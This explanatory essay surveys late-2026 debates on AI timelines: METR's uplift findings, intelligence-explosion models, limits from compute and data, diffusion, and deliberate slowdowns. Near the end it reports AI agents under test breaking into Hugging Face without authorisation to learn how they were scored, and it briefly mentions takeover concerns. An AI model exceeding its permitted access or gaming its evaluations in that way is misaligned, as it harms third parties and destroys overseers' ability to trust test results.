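The most detailed forecast built on METR's findings comes from the AI Futures Project. Its main milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. METR's figures give roughly the same result if AI accounts for four-fifths of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had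 given a less than 4% chance of progress being this fast by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the milestone would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
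| Extend the extra research speed gained per point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion driven by software | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations ignore further speed-up from automation, so they would give too late a date if research kept accelerating. The one based on labour uplift could give too early a date, since people may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The full model includes automation, and its median date is only three months after Lifland and colleagues published it. That date moves later if the model must also match a slower pace in May 2026, when AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

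The February date also depends on a questionable inference about AI's research taste. The full model usually reproduces METR's figure only if AI already had good taste, matching a median researcher's by September 2026. METR published more direct evidence ten days after the forecast. Its staff had judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. Designing tests of AI is only one kind of research, but it requires taste.

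Six methods mostly agree on 2027, but nearly all of them use Anthropic's own figures or METR's interpretation of them, so a mistake there would shift most of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though they think any such errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

Their second milestone is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all office work. They put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35 to 65%. This is the forecast that matters most to people outside the AI companies, because it covers their jobs as well as those of AI researchers.

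The 2027 date for a superhuman researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to make such a system safe. Planning around these forecasts therefore also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is. For example, if the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, the overall chance is 35%.

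Paul Christiano is at least as alarmed. In November 2026 he gave three days of talks and recorded a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, or by about November 2027. Christiano wants development to pause until alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend) and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give a probability, so it's unclear whether Christiano thinks a takeover in that period is likely or only possible.

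Mowshowitz expects slightly slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows down, he expects something close to one by the end of 2028, though he wouldn't be shocked if there were none. He thinks humanity could realistically pass a point of no return during 2027, but probably won't. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks a plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year is as bad as one that assumes they won't.

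### Has AI really sped up research that much?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but by 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI probably explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thought, and that the acceleration, whatever its cause, is weak evidence about superintelligence.

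One of his objections concerns computing. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for *training* but not in the computing used for *experiments*, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly didn't. When AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can make good use of more experiments, so a sensible company would give them more computing. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's that is similar to Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight. In it, progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If experiment computing ran at twice its trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

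*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a follow-up published six days later, puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, assuming that Anthropic raised its research computing in proportion to the labour uplift. A rough check gives a similar answer. If labour and computing rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

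This weakens METR's attribution, but the acceleration remains. By the same formula, experiment computing would have to run at roughly seven times its trend to explain a 1.9-fold pace on its own. The extra computing also may not be a separate cause, since according to Tadepalli, Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive. The objection matters for the forecast either way. Software can be copied at almost no cost, but a company that needs more computing for each round of improvement has to find and pay for the chips. An intelligence explosion that depended on adding chips would be slower and easier for governments to restrict.

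Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports. The figure of 12 came from polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions on Slack, a workplace chat service, to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspects that asking people for a multiple leads them to give large answers, and that few who chose "12x" would have described themselves as 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours with AI, and would probably have needed a full work week without it. He says he might have been tempted to report a fivefold gain if asked, but this was one short stretch of work that suited AI. Self-reports have been wrong before. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

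Tadepalli calculates that if the uplift were as large as 7, Anthropic should be more willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing for experiments, than to give up frontier AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of the computing slows progress in methods by about 15%, which a labour uplift of about 1.3 would offset. The headcount answer also implies an uplift of about 1.3.

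The two figures aren't directly comparable. The OpenAI question was about what the newest models add to GPT-5.2, which was already useful, while Cotra's calculation covers the total uplift since before AI contributed much. The OpenAI answers are also about a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies, though not by much. With a labour uplift of 1.3 and computing power for experiments at twice its trend, the formula gives overall progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. That is near the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic and matches its estimate for all developers together.

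METR ran a small controlled trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which is better evidence than either survey. It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Like the OpenAI survey, the trial compared a newer model with an older one, not with working unaided. Gains between successive models multiply, so four of this size would give a total speed-up of more than 10-fold. But AI does best on narrow tasks with easily checked results, like this one, so the gain on a researcher's whole job is probably smaller.

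For evidence from outside Anthropic, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind's recovery. If a company's internal AI now largely determines how fast it improves, a company with weaker models should fall further behind. Six months earlier, Google's public models were clearly weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Tadepalli had stopped counting Google as a serious competitor. Since then, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon have done very well on benchmarks. Google's own data on research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Tadepalli hasn't seen a good explanation of how Google caught up if internal AI matters so much.

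One reply is that public models are a poor guide to what companies have in private. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration shows only if you count unreleased models. Tadepalli accepts that Google's internal models are probably still behind. Google's return is therefore stronger evidence against one company pulling far ahead than against a general speed-up, which could be helping all three companies.

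Tadepalli's remaining objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to quickly do the further research needed to build AI that outperforms top experts across fields. Mowshowitz similarly argues that companies with such a system could use it to build AI that is better at everything else. Many people who expect this to take longer reject that step. They argue that AI can't become expert in medicine, law or management through AI research alone, because it needs data from those fields, which takes time to collect in the real world. Tadepalli finds this generally plausible but hasn't settled on a view. METR's assessment doesn't settle this question, because it measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks, which gives someone who expects AI to stall on other kinds of tasks no reason to change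 their mind.

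## Why do others expect it to take decades?

Most people who expect AI to take decades accept that it has improved quickly, but dispute how fast it will keep improving. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the short-timeline view into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each prediction says both what will happen and how soon, so a sceptic can agree that all three changes will happen and still expect to retire long before any of them matters.

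The reasons for expecting slower progress add very different amounts of time. Some are arguments only against superintelligence arriving in 2027 or 2028, and are compatible with its arrival in 2032.

### A feedback loop that may be too weak

For an intelligence explosion, AI's contribution to research has to grow faster than the research gets harder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual way of writing this down, which adapts a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be research effort. Then

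growth rate of A = k × R^a ÷ A^b

where k is a constant. The exponent a is at most 1, and usually less, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency (A) doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort (R) doubles too. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^a, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^b. Growth speeds up on its own only if a is larger than b (a/b > 1).

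Small differences in these exponents have large effects. Suppose a is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year. If b is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 5.8 years. If b is 1.2, each doubling takes 52% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 122 years.

There is some evidence on both exponents. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of AI swarms, large groups of AI agents working in parallel. Ord found that a swarm with ten times as many agents achieves only three to five times as much, which implies an a of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. He had hoped for a lower value because it would have made an explosion less likely. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more doubtful that swarms can deliver dramatic gains.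 The exponent b is harder to measure in AI, but in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required increasing research effort.

The model covers only software efficiency, so it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something of a lower bound.

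### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the loop's strength from data on the AI companies. They assume that each year AI methods have become about three times as efficient and research effort has also tripled. For that pace to continue without more people or chips, each year's improvement in AI would have to triple research effort by itself.

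A tripling in efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, a year's improvement in methods would not quite double research effort. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

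*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is much more sceptical. It estimates that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the difference probably comes from the data. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Each increase in ability should speed up research by less than the last, and faster progress would require exponentially more computing and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

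The last of these grounds is much weaker now, because Naam wrote before METR reported on Anthropic. The others still hold. The gap between the two estimates resembles the dispute about labour uplift at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that methods as a whole improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough to meet it. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the threshold should be higher. In a METR research note (2026), two of the same researchers review the reasons an acceleration might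 fizzle out, find none of the evidence overwhelming, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. Suppose growth in staff and chips would produce one unit of progress a year. With a loop strength of 0.6, the better AI adds 0.6 of a unit, which leads to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. At the strength Naam's estimate implies, between 0.1 and 0.2, the total is 1.1 to 1.25. METR's doubled pace falls between these results. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains less than half of the acceleration, Anthropic is closer to Naam's range.

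The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing, and AI makes one step a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training as a whole becomes less than twice as efficient. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

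Each round of improvement, in which an AI helps build a better one, takes time, and this also limits how fast AI can progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that ability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. But growth can still be faster than exponential without this. If each round took at least three months, up to 40 rounds could fit in a decade. The time each round takes is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes days, but not one that takes a few years.

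The wait could be short even if the loop is weak. Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong about an intelligence explosion. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, too little for such an explosion. Todd still thought existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, even without any acceleration. A weak loop would delay AI by decades only if growth in people, chips and money also stopped.

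### Limits on computing, money and data

That growth can't continue for long at its recent rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. According to Todd, the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year, far too slowly to offset that growth.

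Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, an invented figure. If each year's run uses 4.5 times as much computing as the last, and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the cost rises about 3.15-fold a year. It reaches $310 billion after five years and $96 trillion after ten, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. Starting at $100 million would delay this by only two years. Shortages of electric power or capital could end the trend sooner. Computing prices may also stop falling. Todd noted that they rose 30% in four months in early 2026, the first sharp increase.

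Slower growth in computing would considerably slow AI progress. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a year's growth in training computing adds about 10 points to the Epoch index, and a year's progress in methods adds about 7. If training computing grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would add fewer than 3 points, and the total would drop from about 17 points a year to about 10. Companies could move chips to training from experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, but they need experiments to find better methods.

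Progress in methods might slow as well, because some improvements make a big difference only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one 4 times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, past progress in methods partly reflects growth in computing, and better software alone is less likely to cause an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their methods every few months and their computing doesn't grow much in that time.

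Some researchers expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold AI back. Others argue that a shortage is less of a threat because most progress in methods has allowed models to learn more from the same data. Data on tasks like managing a hospital ward, where results take months to appear, would be harder to replace than ordinary text.

So far, the frontier companies' revenue has grown faster than the costs in the example. It rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's figures, which exclude Google's Gemini. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and so for better AI. This second feedback loop doesn't require AI to do any research. But investors still fund much of the companies' spending and could lose patience, and revenue can't outgrow the economy forever.

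These limits therefore do little to rule out AGI in the next several years. They suggest that AI is most likely to surpass people while computing is still growing quickly, and that if it hasn't done so by the mid-2030s, the chance in each later year will be much lower. A forecaster who accepts this could reasonably think AGI will probably arrive either within ten years or not for several decades.

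### Abilities that may be missing

More computing power helps only if it produces the abilities that AI lacks. Sceptics most often mention learning on the job, judgement where nobody can check the answer, physical skill, and forming new concepts.

Even some people who expect AI to surpass human intelligence soon agree that current models learn poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats an argument he has made for a year and a half, that AI models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks people are "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all office work. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but indispensable after a year, while a model that doesn't learn from its work stays at its first-week level.

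Patel expects AI to overcome such limits because he thinks AI research is similar to mathematics. Smith quotes his argument that both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, and that both let AI practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. Wherever those conditions hold, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. If AI research follows the same path, automated researchers might work out how to make models learn on the job.

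Judgement is harder to practise in this way. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that getting good at tasks lasting several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer able to guide a project with a million lines of code. The same may be true of AI as its tasks get longer. METR's poor results with AI-designed evaluations are consistent with this.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such a gap could last. In one version of their model, the abilities that AI research requires are separate from the broad abilities that most other work requires. AI only needs the research abilities to improve itself, so those can accelerate while the broad ones improve slowly. AI might then become superhuman at mathematics, coding and designing algorithms but remain a mediocre manager. This is perhaps the best argument for a long wait, because it is compatible with everything METR found at Anthropic. But it requires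 the two sets of abilities to be largely separate, and Cunningham and colleagues say the clean division is a strong simplification. Progress on narrow tasks could eventually improve the broad abilities too.

Physical skill matters for HLMI but not for AGI. Robots' limited physical skill therefore does little to protect office workers, though it may protect plumbers for several years longer.

The case about new concepts comes from Klainerman (2026), a mathematician known for his work on black holes. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he argues that today's self-improving systems all work towards objectives that people have set. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but only within a framework that people designed. Training a model requires a measure of success, and Klainerman asks what measure could have led to the discovery of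 calculus or quantum mechanics. Models also learn from finished writing, which leaves out most of the thinking behind it. Human thought draws on hunger, pain and fear, and a robot with cameras and limbs would have none of these.

Klainerman compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the parts of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another. Similarly, he argues, improving some components of an AI under human direction is very different from building a system that keeps improving itself. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will make the major advances in AI that require new ideas.

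AI's mathematical results of 2026 are an obvious test of this argument. Klainerman published his essay in October, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and before the Lean communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even a correct proof of a famous conjecture wouldn't settle the question for him, because it might come from extending known methods or from an enormous amount of computation. He wants to see AI produce an explanation like Évariste Galois's work on equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel had already proved that no general formula solves these equations, but Galois explained why, and his explanation transformed algebra.

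The Riemann proof refutes the weaker claim that AI can help only with problems that people could have solved fairly soon anyway, but a proof can be correct without containing an idea like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible.

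His argument has two weak points. Evolution had no measure of success for calculus either. It selected for survival and reproduction, yet produced people who discovered calculus, so a process can produce abilities that nobody specified. Klainerman also believes that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world. Someone who thinks the brain is a physical system has less reason to believe that machines can't do what it does.

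Klainerman's argument applies mainly to superintelligence. Most jobs don't require founding a new branch of mathematics, so a person could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to do most office work by 2032. Even for superintelligence, the argument doesn't imply a date, because finding a missing idea could take one year or forty.

### What past progress suggests

In 2025, Ege Erdil used past rates of progress to argue for multi-decade AI timelines. Any such argument depends on how fast AI has improved and how much further it has to improve.

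Suppose AGI is as far beyond today's systems as the systems of 2024 were beyond those of 2010. Over those 14 years, the computing power used to train AI systems grew about 4.5-fold a year. If methods also improved threefold a year throughout, the combined gain was 13.5-fold a year. The table shows how long it would take to cover the same distance again, starting from the end of 2026.

| Growth in computing per year | Improvement in methods per year | Years needed | Date |
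|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 14 | About 2041 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 24 | About 2051 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 45 | About 2072 |

The middle row is close to the LEAP experts' median of 2050. It assumes only that AI has a long way to go and that growth in computing will slow, which nearly everyone expects at some point. AI progress wouldn't have to stop, and no ability would have to be permanently out of reach.

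The slower forecasts have some support. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Adding more agents and computing power to a problem produces more loss and repetition. The article still predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" in the next few years.

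The weakest part of the calculation is the distance to AGI, which nobody knows how to measure. If that distance is only a quarter of what the calculation assumes, the three waits shrink to about 4, 6 and 11 years. The first is roughly what Todd forecasts if existing trends continue. Two people can therefore agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks a system that can finish a week's work is nearly there and the other thinks there is still too much it can't do.

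Past rates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If METR is right about Anthropic, that period is ending in at least one company. Past rates are still the most direct argument for a date decades away, but the argument holds only if AI's help with research stays modest.

### Deliberate delay

People could also choose to slow AI development. According to Smith, AI safety discussions in San Francisco now centre on whether self-improvement is near and whether to "pace the frontier" to prevent an intelligence explosion.

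On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

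On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its perplexity.

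This plan could delay AI by much more than six weeks, depending on where the companies set the limits and how long the safeguards take. But it is only a proposal, and it would let development continue once the safeguards were ready. Neither company has proposed a delay of decades.

A delay that long would have to cover every serious developer in every country, and restricting computing alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose governments capped training runs at a thousandth of the computing that AGI would need with today's methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run under the cap would be large enough to produce AGI in a little over six years, or in three years if they improved tenfold a year. The cap would slow research on methods that work only at large scale, so the delay might be longer, but governments would still have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better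 methods.

Such a policy is possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for an acceleration were met. Klainerman, who dislikes the idea, thinks public alarm could grow into a movement, similar to climate activism, that demands an outright halt. A thirty-year ban would push AGI beyond the working lives of most adults today, however strong the feedback loop is. But if the ban collapsed after ten years, the chips and much of the knowledge would still exist, and AI might surpass people soon afterwards.

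## Could ordinary life change slowly even if AI surpasses people soon?

An AI that outperforms every doctor won't help patients until hospitals install it, insurers pay for it and someone accepts liability for its mistakes. If those steps take decades, AGI could arrive in 2028 and most people's lives might still look familiar in 2040. The spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use is called *diffusion*. The best-known argument that AI will diffuse slowly comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University.

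### From method to product to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and that its effects will depend on how people take it up. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that those effects will be minor.

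*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from the laboratory to daily life into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan's slides of the same title, for a World Bank conference, apply these stages to software. The method is the large language model, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and in the last stage people might each have software tailored to them.

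Each stage has its own bottleneck, and between method and product it is usually reliability. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 guide to the essay, quotes this as an example of why developers of safety-critical products have to test them slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the guide in draft.

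Physical work adds delay because it has to happen at real-world speed. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, but that took more than two decades because each version had to drive on real roads. Drug trials and economic policy experiments also have to run in the real world, and societies have good reasons not to let AI developers rush them.

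Organisations are also slow to change because much of their knowledge is secret or exists only in employees' heads, so a new AI system can't read it. Some changes require many parties to agree. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

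In the newsletter's September 2025 update, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected a common misreading by explaining that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their view. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't evidence against them. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They admitted in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which they thought was nowhere close. METR's findings at Anthropic make that caveat more important now than when they wrote it.

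Narayanan was still defending the view in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The episode's title matches a point in the original essay, that intelligence alone can't explain human power, because people today have far more control over their surroundings than their distant ancestors had, with nearly the same genes. Tools and institutions account for much of that power, and a very intelligent machine wouldn't automatically control them.

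Narayanan and Kapoor's view is partly advice, which makes it harder to use as a forecast. They predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, but they also want regulators to require supervision. If companies do without it, change could come faster. Even if change is as slow as they expect, life might feel strange. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI.

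### Forty years of electric factories

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They supplied about half by around 1920, when a worker who was 20 at the station's opening was nearly 60. Factory productivity grew rapidly over the next decade.

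Factory buildings caused part of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand wherever the shafts ran. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor brought little gain. The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to abandon it.

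Offices can use AI without new buildings. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day over their existing internet connections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one source of delay, but they think AI will spread only slightly faster as a result, because people still have to change how they work.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining customers have less to gain. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2026) quotes with approval an argument that markets wrongly project the fast middle part indefinitely, and that slower adoption lowers the risk of workers losing their jobs. Projecting the slow early part forward is also a mistake. Electric motors took 17 years to reach 5% of factory power, but only about 20 more to reach half.

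### The slowest step

Economists have another reason to expect gradual change, even where adoption is instant, which is that the steps AI can't do still take time. Suppose AI can do the steps that fill eight hours of a ten-hour job. Even if it does them instantly, the other two hours remain, so output rises at most fivefold, however intelligent the AI is. If AI is only ten times as fast as the worker at its steps, the job takes 2.8 hours and output rises about 3.6-fold. In general, if AI eliminates a share *s* of the working time, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 10 for a share of 90% and 100 for 99%.

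The same reasoning applies to a whole economy if its tasks depend on one another. Cheap, plentiful architectural drawings don't lead to many more houses if the number of bricklayers stays the same.

The gain can be much smaller when the slow step is a wait. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve. Instant design would shorten the total from ten years to eight. A company could test more drugs at once, if it found enough patients, but a person who is ill today would still wait eight years for any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often speeds up steps that weren't holding anything back, because earlier software had already made them fast. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use the time saved to produce more documents, leaving neither better off.

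The tasks AI can't do could slow change, but how much depends on their share of the work. With AGI, that share would be small for many desk jobs, so the limit on output would be very high.

A limit on output also doesn't protect jobs. In the ten-hour example, each worker can produce five times as much. If customers want only twice as much, the firm needs two fifths of its staff. The other three fifths would be looking for other work, even though an economist might call a doubling of output modest.

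### AI that does the adopting

AGI could do much of the work of its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. AGI could read a company's files, interview its staff, write the software that connects it to old systems and train the people who will use it. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six claims, the first of which is that advanced AI will spread slowly.

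Second Thoughts adds that slow organisations may be forced to speed up, because new firms, or countries with few rules, could adopt AI early and take their business, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are law, liability and customers' trust, which an AI can't remove by improving its own design. Their reply is convincing for hospitals and airlines, but less so for translation, advertising or routine programming, where customers can change supplier quickly and mistakes are rarely fatal.

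Even a forecaster who thinks superhuman AI could arrive soon may expect people to keep working for some time afterwards. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a conversation between Ege Erdil, who argued in 2025 for timelines of several decades, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil now gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He also expects AI to be able to control robots for simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by next year, so physical work may not hold back automation for as long as the history of self-driving cars suggests.

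Some harms don't depend on adoption. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own, and reported that they were looking for the answers to a test. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly, it seemed, to learn how OpenAI scored the test (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists, notified the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

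Slow adoption doesn't protect against an attack like this, and might make it worse. A hospital that takes five years to approve AI-based security would face attackers who can use AI without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor consider misuse and recommend making institutions resilient enough to withstand it, but they expect the organisations that would have to build this resilience to change slowly.

Chatbots can also affect anyone with a phone, without any decision by an employer or a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions, and the delusions some users developed in long chatbot conversations, surprised most observers.

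### The same direction at different speeds

Most of this dispute is about speed. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues that their best arguments show at most that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than enthusiasts expect, and change the world more gradually. The arguments don't show that the eventual outcome will be different. Narayanan and Kapoor are a good example, since they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have large effects on work.

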